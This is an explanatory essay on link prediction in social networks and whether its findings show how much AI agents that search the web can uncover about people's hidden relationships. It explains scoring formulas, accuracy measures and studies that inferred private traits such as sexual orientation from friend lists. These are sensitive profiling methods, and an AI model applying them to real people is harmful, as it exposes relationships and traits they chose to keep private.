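# Link prediction and AI agents: what visible friendships reveal about hidden relationships

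## The question and what is needed to judge it

Link prediction is a technique from network science for estimating which ties between people exist, or will soon form, but are missing from the available record. Social media companies use it to suggest friends. Researchers have tested it for more than two decades on scientists, students, phone users and Facebook members, usually where the true ties were known, so there is a great deal of evidence about how well it works. AI agents can now work out relationships too, but they do it largely by searching and reading the web. Whether the older results show how much these agents can uncover depends on which relationship is being sought, who is looking for it, and what it would take for results from one technique to apply to the other.

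### One relationship, two routes

A visible tie is a relationship that the observer, meaning whoever is trying to infer relationships, can look up, for example because it appears in a public friend list. A hidden tie exists but is not in any record the observer can look up. An invented couple, Ines and Marek, have a hidden tie because neither profile mentions the other and neither of them is in the other's friend list.

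One way to find the couple is to compare their visible friends. Suppose that Ines's and Marek's friend lists are both public and have eleven people in common. A program can count these shared friends, perhaps giving some more weight than others, and do the same for every other pair of people not listed as friends. If Ines and Marek rank near the top, the program flags them as a probable tie, based only on who their friends are.

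The other way is to look at public pages instead of the friend lists. A running club's results page lists Ines and Marek on the same relay team, a caption in a cousin's wedding album names them side by side, and a charity thanks them for a joint donation. No page calls them a couple, and neither of them wrote any of it, but a reader who found all three would probably guess that they are one. These pages are examples of public traces, which include anything about a person that a stranger can find online, whoever published it.

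Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* that the average person used to be protected by the cost of an investigation, and that AI agents erode this protection. These agents are language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, that search, read and use tools over many steps, deciding each step themselves. The agent in the study matched professional investigators on questions about consenting volunteers' family, relationships and location, at an eighteenth of the cost. One volunteer had not expected it to find the link to their father, "since neither of us ever wrote this publicly".

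An agent on this route has to establish that the Marek in the relay team is the right Marek. This is identity matching, deciding whether two accounts, names or records belong to the same person. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) found in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that language models can do this from raw text across different platforms, whereas classical methods needed structured data such as film ratings. A scoring program for link prediction usually starts after this step, with each person already one entry in a table.

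### Why friends and similarities are evidence

A network, or graph, is a set of people and the ties recorded between them. Researchers call the people nodes and the ties edges or links. What counts as a tie depends on the record. *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks* (Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg, 2004), which popularised the problem, links two physicists if they have written a paper together. Other studies link people who are Facebook friends or who have phoned each other.

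The eleven people on both friend lists are common neighbours of Ines and Marek, meaning that each has a tie to both. Counting them helps us judge whether Ines and Marek have a tie, because two people with a common neighbour tend to have one themselves. This tendency is called triadic closure, an idea the sociologist Georg Simmel suggested in 1908. It occurs because a shared friend introduces people, invites them to the same parties and gives them a reason to trust each other.

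Triadic closure is only a tendency, and its strength varies a lot between networks. Among Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg's physicists, between 71% and 83% of new collaborations joined two people who had no common neighbour. Kalyani, Mathi and Sett (2025), in *Evaluating link prediction*, removed a tenth of the friendships from a Facebook sample and found that 99.8% of the removed pairs they tested still had a common neighbour. That figure somewhat overstates the tendency, because the sample centres on a single user and that user's connections, and two friends of one person have at least that person in common. In a network of private messages between students, only about half of the new ties joined people with a common neighbour.

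The other regularity is homophily, the tendency of tied people to resemble each other. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), a review of several decades of sociology, reports it for marriage, friendship, advice and work, and even for appearing together in a public place. Race and ethnicity divide American networks most, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender in roughly that order. In one national survey, only 8% of adults who named at least two confidants named anyone of another race, less than a seventh of the mixing that random choice would produce. Such patterns come partly from preference and partly from who is around to meet. For someone trying to find a hidden tie, homophily is more useful for narrowing the list of candidates than for identifying a particular person. Ines and Marek may be the same age, live in the same town and have gone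 to the same university, but the same is true of thousands of people who have never met either of them.

The standard definition of link prediction covers both regularities. *Link Prediction in Complex Networks* (2010), a survey of the field, describes the task as estimating how likely a link between two nodes is, given the observed links and the nodes' attributes.

### Future, missing and concealed ties

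If the program ranks Ines and Marek first, they may be strangers who are about to meet, they may have known each other for years while the observer's copy of the network lacks the entry, or they may have chosen to keep the relationship off their profiles. Much of the literature calls all three cases link prediction. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, describe link prediction as the inference of "undisclosed, unobserved, or future contacts". *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015) defines the task as predicting whether there "is or will be" a link, and puts lost and hidden links in one category. A recent review, *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), still covers missing, future and temporal links under a single objective.

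Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg tried to predict only future ties, meaning the edges that would be added to a network between one snapshot and a later time. They ran their methods on collaborations from 1994 to 1996 and checked the predictions against collaborations from 1997 to 1999. A correct prediction would be false if read as a claim about the present, because two physicists who first wrote together in 1998 were not co-authors in 1996. The collaborations were not hidden either. They mention inferring missing links as a related but different problem, and note that security researchers hoped to use link prediction to guess which suspects were working together unobserved.

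A missing tie is one that exists but was not recorded. Researchers usually simulate missing ties by deleting recorded ones at random, then test whether a method can recover them. Real gaps are seldom random. For example, a whole circle of friends may fail to answer a survey, or the researcher may have started from a few people and followed their contacts outward. In *Link Prediction Accuracy on Real-World Networks Under Non-Uniform Missing Edge Patterns*, He, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) simulated 20 such patterns of missing ties in 250 networks and found that the methods' accuracy varied significantly with the pattern.

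*How to Hide One's Relationships from Link Prediction Algorithms* (Waniek, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes ties that an observer cannot see because data are scarce from ties that people deliberately conceal. The distinction matters because someone who conceals a tie can also change the evidence that would reveal it. Ines, for example, could also remove a few of the eleven mutual friends from her list.

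Two studies have measured how much the difference between future and missing ties matters, with somewhat different results. Kalyani and colleagues tested 58 methods on nine networks whose ties carried dates. For future ties, they built each network from the earliest 75% of interactions and tested on the rest. For missing ties, they ignored the dates and removed a random 10%. The methods scored higher on future ties in nearly every network. In seven of the nine networks, the ranking of the methods on one test bore almost no relation to their ranking on the other, so a method that predicts future ties well will not necessarily find missing ones. Some of the networks are not social (one maps connections between parts of the internet), so the size of the effect for personal ties is uncertain.

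The earlier study, Cooke's (2006) master's dissertation *Link prediction and link detection in sequences of large social networks*, used "link detection" to mean finding an existing tie that someone has hidden on purpose or through negligence. In a large network of people exchanging messages, Cooke deleted existing ties to simulate hidden ones and compared them with ties that were about to form. The hidden ties had nearly twice as many common neighbours on average, but the averages were only 0.04 and 0.02 per pair, so at most about four pairs in a hundred had any. A statistical model using all the available measures told the two kinds of tie apart in only 64% of cases, against 50% by chance, and Cooke concluded that researchers were mostly right to treat link detection and link prediction as one problem. Common neighbours were too rare in that network to help much in telling the ties apart,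 so the result gives no reassurance about denser networks.

In both studies, the "hidden" ties were ordinary recorded ties that nobody had concealed; a researcher had deleted them and left everything around them in place.

### Whether a tie exists and what kind it is

Suppose the program correctly predicts that Ines and Marek know each other. Their colleagues may already know that. Ines and Marek keep their romantic relationship private, and a prediction that some tie exists does not reveal it. Horvát and colleagues observe that two people may be kin, engaged or workmates, and may like or dislike each other, but a platform may record only the presence or absence of a "friendship".

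The number of mutual friends two people have is a poor guide to the kind of tie between them. In *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013) studied about 1.3 million Facebook users who had declared a spouse or partner, and tried to pick out the partner from each user's friends using only the pattern of friendships. Everyone in the sample had at least 50 friends, so a random guess would have been right at most 2% of the time. Choosing the friend with the most mutual friends was right 24.7% of the time. This method often fails because a group of colleagues or old classmates all know one another, so any two of them share many friends without being especially close. A partner tends to know some of the user's colleagues, family and classmates, and these people mostly do not know each other. Backstrom and Kleinberg turned this into a measure called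 dispersion, which is high when a pair's mutual friends have few connections among themselves. The best version of the measure was right about half the time overall and 60.7% of the time for married users.

This is strong evidence that structure can reveal what kind of tie two people have. But the method chose from a list of existing friends, so the tie itself was already visible, and the researchers knew in advance that each user had a partner. The method could not find Marek, who is not on Ines's list, and it was not built to decide whether Ines has a partner. The measure also has trouble separating partners from relatives. When Backstrom and Kleinberg counted either a partner or a family member as correct, the success rate rose from 50.6% to 68.8%.

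Homophily does little to identify the kind of tie between two people. McPherson and colleagues found the pattern to be very similar across relationships as different as marriage and mere contact, though stronger where two people have several kinds of relationship at once. So a resemblance between Ines and Marek supports the guess that they know each other but leaves the kind of tie largely open. Text can show both. A caption that reads "my sister and her boyfriend" gives the existence and the kind of the tie, provided that the caption is accurate and the reader identifies the right people.

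### Who is looking

Whether a tie is hidden depends on who is looking. A platform has its members' confirmed contacts and, where members upload their address books, many of their contacts with outsiders. Horvát and colleagues showed that these data can be enough to predict ties between two people who have never joined. Someone with a released network has a file that a company or research group published or passed on, often with the names replaced by codes. A stranger on the open web has only public traces, and an agent working for that stranger starts with the same traces.

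The same relationship can be hidden from one of these observers and obvious to another. If Ines and Marek exchange messages on the platform every night, the platform hardly needs to predict their relationship. An accuracy figure from a platform's own data therefore measures the predictions of an observer who knows far more about friendships than a stranger does, but may know less about weddings, relay teams and donations.

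### What "carries over" could mean

Older studies are attractive partly because they are so large. Facebook already had the answers for Backstrom and Kleinberg's 1.3 million users, whereas Paleka and colleagues needed volunteers who would agree to an investigation of their own lives. If results from link prediction carried over to agents, they could replace a lot of slow, expensive and intrusive testing. But people could mean quite different things by "carried over".

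The most modest claim is that the same method works for an agent. An agent that has collected friend lists could run a scoring program on them, or reason informally that two people with eleven friends in common probably know each other. This requires that the agent can obtain enough of the network and that triadic closure holds in that part. The claim does not establish how often the agent would be right, or whether agents use friend lists when they can also read the rest of the web.

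A stronger claim is that a success rate from a link-prediction paper is a fair forecast of an agent's accuracy. For that to hold, the agent's task would need the same target, a similar pool of candidates and a similar share of real ties among them. Published figures depend heavily on these conditions. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg's best method was right on about 16% of its predictions of future co-authors among physicists, and Backstrom and Kleinberg's was right about half the time when picking out a known partner from known friends. Neither figure is a natural forecast for an agent trying to work out whether Ines is seeing anyone.

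Another possibility is that the accuracy does not transfer but still sets a limit. It could be a lower limit, because an agent can use a link-prediction program and add whatever it reads, so it should do at least as well as the program alone. That seems right where the agent has the same network data, but a stranger's agent usually will not have Facebook's. An upper limit is harder to defend, because the pattern of friendships would have to contain all the evidence. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg, who deliberately restricted themselves to that pattern, noted that many collaborations form for reasons outside the network. One accurate page that names Ines and Marek as a couple would identify them even if they had no friends in common. A limit on what scoring can find would therefore limit agents only if such pages, and combinations of pages that reveal the same thing, were rare for the ties that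 people conceal.

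## Scoring a possible tie from visible friendships

A program that ranks pairs such as Ines and Marek follows the same steps whichever formula it uses. The analyst fixes the set of people, because the program cannot predict a tie to someone missing from its data. The program then lists every pair with no recorded tie. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a thousand people make 499,500 pairs, and in most social networks nearly all of them are unconnected. The program scores each unconnected pair, sorts the list from highest score to lowest, and predicts a tie for every pair above a cutoff.

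The scores only need to rank the pairs. The classic formulas do not produce probabilities, so a pair that scores 12 is not necessarily twice as likely to have a tie as a pair that scores 6. Choosing how many of the top pairs to predict as ties is a separate step. A researcher who has hidden 500 ties can choose the top 500 pairs, but an outside observer does not know how many ties are missing.

### Five formulas and a worked example

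Ana has 4 visible friends and Ben has 3. Ana and Ben are not listed as friends, but Carla and Dev appear on both lists. Carla has 4 friends in total and Dev has 50. In the table, s is the number of friends two people share, k(x) is the number of friends person x has, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Score | Formula | Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | s | 2 |
| Jaccard | s ÷ (k(Ana) + k(Ben) − s) | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 |
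| Adamic/Adar | 1 ÷ ln k(z), added up over each shared friend z | 0.72 + 0.26 = 0.98 |
| Preferential attachment | k(Ana) × k(Ben) | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Katz | β × p₁ + β² × p₂ + β³ × p₃ + …, where pₙ is the number of n-step chains between the two people | at least 0.005 if β = 0.05 |

The common-neighbours score applies triadic closure by counting the friends two people share. It favours people with long friend lists, since two people with 500 friends each may share ten by accident. Jaccard's coefficient corrects for this by dividing the count by the number of different people on the two lists combined. Ana and Ben have five friends between them and share two, so they score 0.4. The correction does not always help. In Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg's five networks of physicists, Jaccard did slightly better than plain counting in two and worse in three.

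Preferential attachment is based on the idea that people with many ties tend to gain more. Shared friends don't count, so any two popular people get a high score, even if they live on different continents and have no friends in common.

The Katz score counts every chain of ties between two people and gives longer chains less weight. The number β, which is between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weight falls. With β at 0.05, each shared friend forms a two-step chain that adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the score, and each three-step chain, such as one through a friend of Ana's who knows a friend of Ben's, adds only 0.000125. Unlike the neighbour-based scores, Katz can rank two people who share no friends. The sum is finite only if β is smaller than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, the grid of ones and zeros that records who is tied to whom.

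Longer chains also help rank pairs that have the same score. Lü, Jin and Zhou (2009), in *Effective and Efficient Similarity Index for Link Prediction of Complex Networks*, simulated a network of 1,000 nodes with ten ties each. Counting common neighbours gave 94% of the pairs a score of zero, and about 80% of the remaining pairs a score of one, so the program had no basis for ranking thousands of pairs against each other. They therefore added a small amount, such as 0.01, to a pair's score for each three-step chain. In their simulations this was about as accurate as Katz and much quicker to compute, because Katz's computing time grows with the cube of the number of people.

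### Why a friend with few friends counts for more

Elif and Farid also share two friends, Dev (50 friends) and Greta (200 friends). Common neighbours gives this pair a score of 2, the same as Ana and Ben. Adamic/Adar gives it 0.26 + 0.19, or about 0.44, less than half of Ana and Ben's 0.98. The whole difference comes from sharing Greta instead of Carla.

This is reasonable because a shared friend who knows more people could have brought together many more pairs. Carla's four friends make 6 pairs, Dev's fifty make 1,225 and Greta's two hundred make 19,900. Greta may be a teacher or run a shop, and most of the people she knows have probably never met. Carla's four friends are more likely to come from one family or one shared flat. Having Carla in common is therefore much stronger evidence of a tie between Ana and Ben than having Greta in common is of a tie between Elif and Farid.

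Adamic and Adar designed the measure to decide when two personal home pages were related, and gave more weight to features that few other pages had. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg adapted it to networks by treating each neighbour as a feature. In their network of condensed-matter physicists, the weighting replaced more than half of the 1,150 pairs that plain counting predicted, and raised the number of correct predictions from 69 to 92.

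The logarithm is a modelling choice that discounts popular friends fairly gently. Greta has fifty times as many friends as Carla but still counts for about a quarter as much. Resource allocation, another common score, divides by the number of friends rather than its logarithm, which gives Ana and Ben 0.27 and Elif and Farid only 0.025. Both scores require the observer to know how many friends each shared friend has. Someone who can see only ten of Greta's 200 friends would give her too much weight and score Elif and Farid too high.

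### What the formulas achieved on physicists

Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg built a co-authorship network from each of five sections of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, and used the collaborations of 1994–96 to predict the new ones of 1997–99. They tested only authors with at least three papers in each period, which left between 486 and 1,790 people per network. They cut each ranked list at the number of new collaborations that actually formed, which gave the programs information an outside observer would lack.

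Random guesses were right between 0.15% and 0.48% of the time, depending on the network. Common neighbours did 18 to 47 times better than random guessing, Adamic/Adar 17 to 55 times, a simple version of Katz 17 to 50 times, and preferential attachment only 5 to 15 times. Ranking pairs by the length of the shortest chain between them also did relatively poorly, because short chains connect almost everybody. The psychologist Jean Piaget, for example, is three co-authorships from the mathematician Paul Erdős, as close as most mathematicians are.

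These gains are large but start from a very low level. Adamic/Adar's 55-fold gain, the largest for any method, meant that about 8% of its predictions were right. The method that reached 16% was a variant of Katz that first deletes the weakest ties in the network.

The success rates were low for two reasons. Most new collaborations joined people with no co-author in common, and neighbour-based scores are the same for these pairs as for complete strangers. Also, most unconnected pairs who did share a co-author never went on to write together. In the condensed-matter network, only 190 of the 5,145 such pairs later collaborated, so even a perfect method limited to them would have been right on at most 190 of its 1,150 predictions. Adamic/Adar found about half of those 190.

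Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg also ran the test without the pairs that shared a co-author. Katz still beat chance in all five networks, by a factor of 5 to 31 with one typical setting. So longer chains carry some information about ties between people with nobody in common, though much less reliably across networks.

### Using similarity as evidence

The gain over chance also depended on how varied the people in the network were. Common neighbours did only 6 times better than chance for authors at two conferences in theoretical computer science, but 71 times better for all five physics sections merged together and 147 times better for Citeseer, a broad database of papers collected from the web.

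Much of the 147-fold gain on Citeseer probably came from sorting people into groups, and much less from picking out the right two people within a group. In a broad collection, a random guess usually pairs people from unrelated fields, so a method can beat it easily by keeping to pairs within the same field. At the two conferences, everyone already worked in the same field, and no method Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg tried beat chance by more than about seven times.

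Homophily has the same limitation. Analysts usually apply it by training a classifier, a program that learns from examples to tell ties from non-ties. For each pair of people, the analyst records features such as the number of shared friends, the difference in age, and whether the two live in the same town or went to the same school. In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, the program multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights that best separate the known ties from the known non-ties. If people in this network mostly befriend others from their own school, "same school" gets a large weight.

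Some features deserve more weight than others, because friends resemble each other in some ways but not all. *Measure of Node Similarity in Multilayer Networks* (2016) compared people connected by phone calls, text messages and physical proximity. Connected people were similar in background, behaviour and attitudes, and weakly similar in extraversion, but not in conscientiousness, agreeableness or neuroticism. They were less alike in openness than expected by chance.

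A useful feature must also be one that unconnected people rarely share. In a student community described in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Facebook Friends Closer* (2014), even unconnected students were highly similar on some characteristics, so similarity on these did little to predict who knew whom. Musical taste was much more useful because unconnected students had almost no taste in common.

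Even a feature that predicts friendship well usually leaves a large group of candidates. Suppose Ana has 100 friends in her town of 10,000 people, and half of those friends belong to a group of 500 who share her age and neighbourhood. Someone in that group has a 10% chance of being her friend, compared with about 0.5% for someone outside it. People in the group are about twenty times as likely to be her friends, but 90% of them are not. More features would shrink the group further, but people who are alike in one way are often alike in others, so each additional feature tends to remove fewer people than the last. Shared friends are more specific because they depend on whom Ana knows, not just on what kind of person she is.

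### Working backwards from friends to traits

Homophily can also be used in reverse. If the friendships are visible but Ana's profile is private, her friends' profiles may reveal her traits. In *To Join or Not to Join*, Zheleva and Getoor (2009) tested this on several social media sites by treating a random half of the profiles as private and trying to predict the hidden traits. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for 9,179 users of the photo-sharing site Flickr and for first-year students at a small college on Facebook.

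| Method | Country (Flickr) | Gender (Facebook) | Political views (Facebook) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common answer | 27.7 | 50.0 | 56.5 |
| Take the majority among the person's friends | 28.4 | 50.2 | 57.6 |
| Train a classifier on which individuals the person is friends with | 56.5 | 68.6 | 58.1 |
| Train a classifier on which groups the person belongs to | 63.5 | 73.4 | 45.2 |

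The obvious method, taking a majority vote among friends, was almost useless. Only 23.5% of friendships on Flickr joined people from the same country. Groups were much better evidence. Using only the most informative ones, Zheleva and Getoor could place about half of the private Flickr users with 84% accuracy. One such group, whose obscure name was the title of a Mexican magazine, helped them place a user who claimed to come from all over the world. No method did much better than the baseline on political views. The Facebook data had no real groups, so Zheleva and Getoor used favourite books, music and films instead, which may explain the poor result in the last row.

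Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, offer an explanation for why the identities of someone's friends reveal so much when the friends' own traits reveal so little. They studied Facebook friendships at 97 American colleges in 2005, where gender homophily was slight. At Amherst College, for example, 55% of women's friendships were with women and 51% of men's were with men, close to what random mixing would produce. But some students, whatever their own gender, had friends who were nearly all of one gender, a pattern Altenburger and Ugander call monophily.

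Suppose Dev is a man and nearly all of his friends are women. If Ana's gender is hidden, her friendship with Dev suggests that she is a woman. The evidence comes from Dev's other friends, who are Ana's friends of friends. A classifier trained on individual friendships can learn that Dev's friends are mostly women, whereas a majority vote among Ana's friends would count Dev as evidence that she is a man. In simulated networks with monophily and no homophily, methods that used only friends did no better than guessing, while those that used friends of friends did well.

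Altenburger and Ugander conclude more generally that homophily can be statistically significant and still have little predictive power. A slight preference for friends of one's own gender is easy to detect across thousands of friendships but is little help in predicting any one person's gender. However, both studies hid traits at random. People who choose to hide a trait may differ from those who reveal it, so the success rates might not hold for them.

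In 2007 two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, used the same idea to predict sexual orientation, a much more sensitive trait than gender or country. According to the abstract quoted by FlowingData, they analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles from the MIT network and found that the share of a user's friends who identified as gay men was strongly correlated with the user's own orientation. Times Higher Education's *‘Too much information’* reports that this share was 3 to 18.3 times higher for gay men than for straight men. The predictions were less successful for women and bisexual people.

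The evidence for the accuracy of these predictions is weak. Discover's *Computer Program Can "Out" Gay Facebook Users* notes that the two students could not check all of them and relied partly on knowledge of people that didn't come from Facebook. They would have known some fellow students well and others not at all, so the checked cases were hardly a random sample. The correlation is much better supported than the claim that a program could reliably identify a particular man as gay.

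These studies matter for finding hidden ties, although none of them found one. When a profile leaves a trait blank, an observer can give a tie classifier an inferred value instead. If the program infers that Ana comes from Mexico, it can raise the scores of other Mexicans in the network. If that inference is wrong, it raises the wrong people's scores, and even a correct one identifies only a group of likelier friends, not a specific friend.

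### Combining and learning the scores

Researchers no longer need to choose one formula in advance. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2019) compared 203 predictors on 548 networks, 124 of them social, in *Stacking Models for Nearly Optimal Link Prediction in Complex Networks*. They hid a random 20% of the ties in each network. No predictor was best on every network, though common neighbours and similar local measures were among the most useful on social networks.

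They then combined the predictors using a technique called stacking. One program computes many scores for each pair, and a second learns from the visible ties how much weight to give each score in that network. Here the second program was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It might learn, for instance, that a high Adamic/Adar score is strong evidence of a tie unless both people have very long friend lists.

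On the social networks, the best combination gave a real tie a higher score than a non-tie 98% of the time. About 89% of the ties it predicted were real, and it found 88% of the hidden ones. Individual predictors based on dividing the network into communities were right on only about 30% of their predictions, so stacking made a large difference. Most of the 203 predictors were unnecessary, since accuracy across all the networks rose quickly with the first ten and stopped improving after about thirty.

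These results look far better than the 16% that Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg achieved, but the tasks were very different. Ghasemian and colleagues removed existing ties at random and then tried to recover them, so most of the friendships around each missing tie were still there. A person who hides a whole circle of friends would leave far fewer visible friendships to predict from. Ghasemian and colleagues also suggest that social networks may look easy to predict partly because researchers designed most of the methods with such networks in mind.

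Stacking still depends on people to invent the scores, whereas a graph neural network learns its own from the friendship network. *A Survey on GNN-based Link Prediction* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes graph neural networks as the leading approach to link prediction and divides their usual design into an encoder and a decoder.

The encoder begins with a list of numbers for each person, which may record age, town or other attributes. It then updates Ana's list by mixing in her friends' lists, using learned weights, and does the same for everybody else at the same time. After one round Ana's numbers reflect her friends, and after two rounds they also reflect her friends' friends. The decoder turns the finished lists for Ana and Ben into a score for the pair. In the simplest version it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, so people with similar lists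 get high scores. Training adjusts the weights until known ties score higher than pairs without a tie. One program can therefore learn from both attributes and the pattern of friendships.

The encoder summarises Ana and Ben separately, so the program may detect that they belong to the same kind of circle but miss that they both know Carla, a possible clue to a hidden tie. Some newer methods therefore analyse the two people together. SEAL, one of the best known, extracts the part of the network around both people and labels everyone in it by their position relative to the pair, so that shared friends can be identified.

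More complicated methods do not always perform better. *A Theoretical Perspective on Link Prediction Heuristics* (2026) cites evidence that common neighbours and resource allocation sometimes beat neural methods by large margins. In Ghasemian and colleagues' comparison, an early graph neural network ranked real ties above non-ties 95% of the time on social networks, but only 9% of the ties it predicted were real. Researchers still use the old scores as baselines. *Missing Links in Public Email and Covert Networks* (2026), for example, uses common neighbours and Adamic/Adar.

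The simple scores are still used partly because they suit friendships particularly well. *A Hybrid TGN-SEAL Model for Dynamic Graph Link Prediction* (2026) notes that people with more shared neighbours are more likely to connect in social networks, but that this assumption fails in some other kinds of network. In a citation network, many linked papers have no neighbours in common, so a method has to follow longer chains to find any evidence of a link. A learned method therefore has more room to improve on common neighbours in citation networks than in friendship networks.

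Most learned methods also need training on each new network, which takes time and a reasonable number of known ties. *AtlasULP* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a single model that was trained on networks from several fields and can be applied to new ones without retraining. For each pair, the model receives measures of neighbourhood overlap, including some that give extra weight to shared neighbours with few ties, and measures of the strength of chains of different lengths. These measures are closely related to common neighbours, Adamic/Adar and Katz. The model uses a sample of the new network's visible ties to determine which measures matter there. It outperformed earlier methods across networks from six fields.

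A ready-made model of this kind would make link prediction easier for someone without the data or skill to train their own. They would still have to see just as much of the network. To score Ana and Ben, the model needs their friend lists and those of the people around them, already matched to the right individuals.

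## Turning a score into the probability of a tie

Suppose one of these programs puts Ines and Marek near the top of its list. The probability that they have a tie depends on both their score and how rare ties are among the pairs the program compared. When ties are rare, a program can rank pairs very well and still be wrong about most of the pairs it predicts have ties.

### Ten thousand pairs and fifty ties

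In a hypothetical set of 10,000 pairs of people who are not listed as friends, 50 pairs have a hidden tie. The base rate, the share of these pairs that have a tie, is therefore 0.5%. The program flags 80% of the real ties, which is 40 pairs. It also flags 5% of the 9,950 pairs without a tie, which is about 498. Only 40 of the roughly 538 flagged pairs have a tie.

| Measure | Question it answers | In this example |
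|---|---|---|
| Recall | What share of the real ties did the program flag? | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| False-positive rate | What share of the non-ties did it flag? | 498 of 9,950, or 5% |
| Precision | What share of the flagged pairs are real ties? | 40 of 538, or 7% |
| AUC | How often does a random real tie score higher than a random non-tie? | About 0.96 |

Recall is the share of pairs with a tie that the program flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of pairs without a tie that it flags. Someone looking at a flagged pair doesn't know whether the tie exists, so they need precision, the share of flagged pairs that have a tie.

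AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots recall against the false-positive rate. Both rise as an analyst lowers the cutoff. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC covers every possible cutoff, so the results at one cutoff do not determine it. The 0.96 here depends on the assumption that the scores of ties and of non-ties each follow a bell curve, with the same spread.

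Plain accuracy, the share of all pairs that the program classifies correctly, is even less useful. This program's accuracy is about 95%, while a program that never predicted a tie would reach about 99.5%.

### How the choice of candidates changes the answer

The same calculation is easier to adapt when written as odds. Before the program runs, the odds that a pair has a tie are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. The program flags 80% of ties and 5% of non-ties, so it is 16 times as likely to flag a tie as a non-tie. This is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives the odds that a flagged pair has a tie, which are 16 to 199, or a probability of about 7%.

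Now suppose the base rate is 10%, while the program and its AUC stay the same. The starting odds are 1 to 9, the odds for a flagged pair are 16 to 9, and the probability of a tie is 64%.

In real networks, ties are usually much rarer than in either example. *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods*, by Yang, Lichtenwalter and Chawla, reports 4,955 non-ties for every new tie in a network of condensed-matter physicists. *Limitations and Alternatives for the Evaluation of Large-scale Link Prediction* (2016) gives an example with 99,989 non-ties for every tie. The table applies the same likelihood ratio of 16 to each case.

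| Non-ties per tie | Where the ratio comes from | Probability that a flagged pair has a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A test with equal numbers of ties and non-ties | 94% |
| 9 | A base rate of 10% | 64% |
| 199 | The 10,000 pairs above | 7% |
| 4,955 | The physicists | 0.3% |
| 99,989 | The large network | 0.02% |

At the last ratio, a program that caught 80% of ties would have to flag fewer than one in 100,000 non-ties for half of the pairs it flagged to be real ties. Almost all of the curve used to calculate the AUC covers cutoffs that flag too many non-ties to be useful.

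The kind of tie matters too. If this program is used to find Ines's partner among 10,000 people in her town, at most one candidate is right, so a flag would be correct less than 0.2% of the time.

An observer can improve the odds by choosing better candidates, for example by considering only people who work with Ines, but the likelihood ratio may not stay at 16. Suppose the observer keeps only pairs with at least three mutual friends, and this raises the base rate to 10%. A program that counts mutual friends is now less able to tell ties from non-ties, because all the remaining pairs have several. If it flags 80% of the ties in this group and 40% of the non-ties, the ratio is only 2, and the probability that a flagged pair is a tie is 18%, compared with 64% if the ratio had stayed at 16. The observer also misses every tie between people with fewer than three mutual friends. Evidence that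 has little to do with mutual friends, such as a shared surname, would remain more useful.

### What a high AUC leaves open

A stricter cutoff can raise precision. If the scores follow the two bell curves, the analyst could raise the cutoff until the program caught only 10 of the 50 ties. It would then flag about four non-ties, so 70% of its predictions would be right.

But another program could have almost the same AUC and produce a useless list. Suppose that 500 non-ties score higher than all 50 ties, and the other 9,450 score lower. Each tie still outranks 95% of the non-ties, so the AUC is 0.95, but the first 500 pairs on the list are all wrong. Menand and Seshadhri (2024) use this argument in *Link prediction using low-dimensional node embeddings* to explain how a weak predictor can get an excellent AUC. A large network has so many non-ties that ten false leads for every real tie barely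 change the AUC.

They also measured how accurate the top of the list is. They hid a random 20% of the ties in several networks and had each method rank possible partners for each person. They then counted how many of a person's top ten were hidden ties and divided by ten, or by the person's number of hidden ties if that was smaller, so a method could still get a perfect score for someone with only three hidden ties. These are some of the results for BlogCatalog, a social network of about 10,000 bloggers.

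| Method | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve | Average top-ten score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOP-Rec | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Adamic/Adar | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Common neighbours | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Walklets | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Role2Vec | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.02 |

Adamic/Adar and Walklets have nearly the same AUC, but Adamic/Adar is more than twice as good at identifying a particular blogger's hidden ties. On a network of scientific co-authors, a method called BoostNE had an AUC of 0.92 but an average top-ten score of 0.00. The precision-recall curve should be more informative than AUC because precision depends on the base rate. But Menand and Seshadhri followed the usual practice of computing it on equal numbers of ties and non-ties, so it overstated performance as much as AUC did.

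A top-ten score of 0.27 is much less impressive than 0.95 sounds, but it is still far better than picking ten of 10,000 bloggers at random. The per-person score is the relevant one for an observer investigating Ines in particular. Someone searching a whole network for any hidden tie can instead take the most confident predictions wherever they occur, and Menand and Seshadhri accept that their measure may not suit that task.

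HOP-Rec, Walklets, Role2Vec and BoostNE are embedding methods, which give each person a short list of numbers, here 128. They usually score a pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results (the dot product), as the simplest graph neural networks do. Menand and Seshadhri proved a limit on such scores. In their proof, a tie between Ana and Ben stands out if Ben's score makes up at least a fixed share of the total of all Ana's scores, ignoring minus signs, and Ana's score makes up at least that share of Ben's total. For the number of ties that stand out to grow in proportion to the number of people, the length of the lists must grow almost in proportion too. With short lists, Ana's numbers partly match those of many strangers, and these small scores add up to far more than the scores of her few friends.

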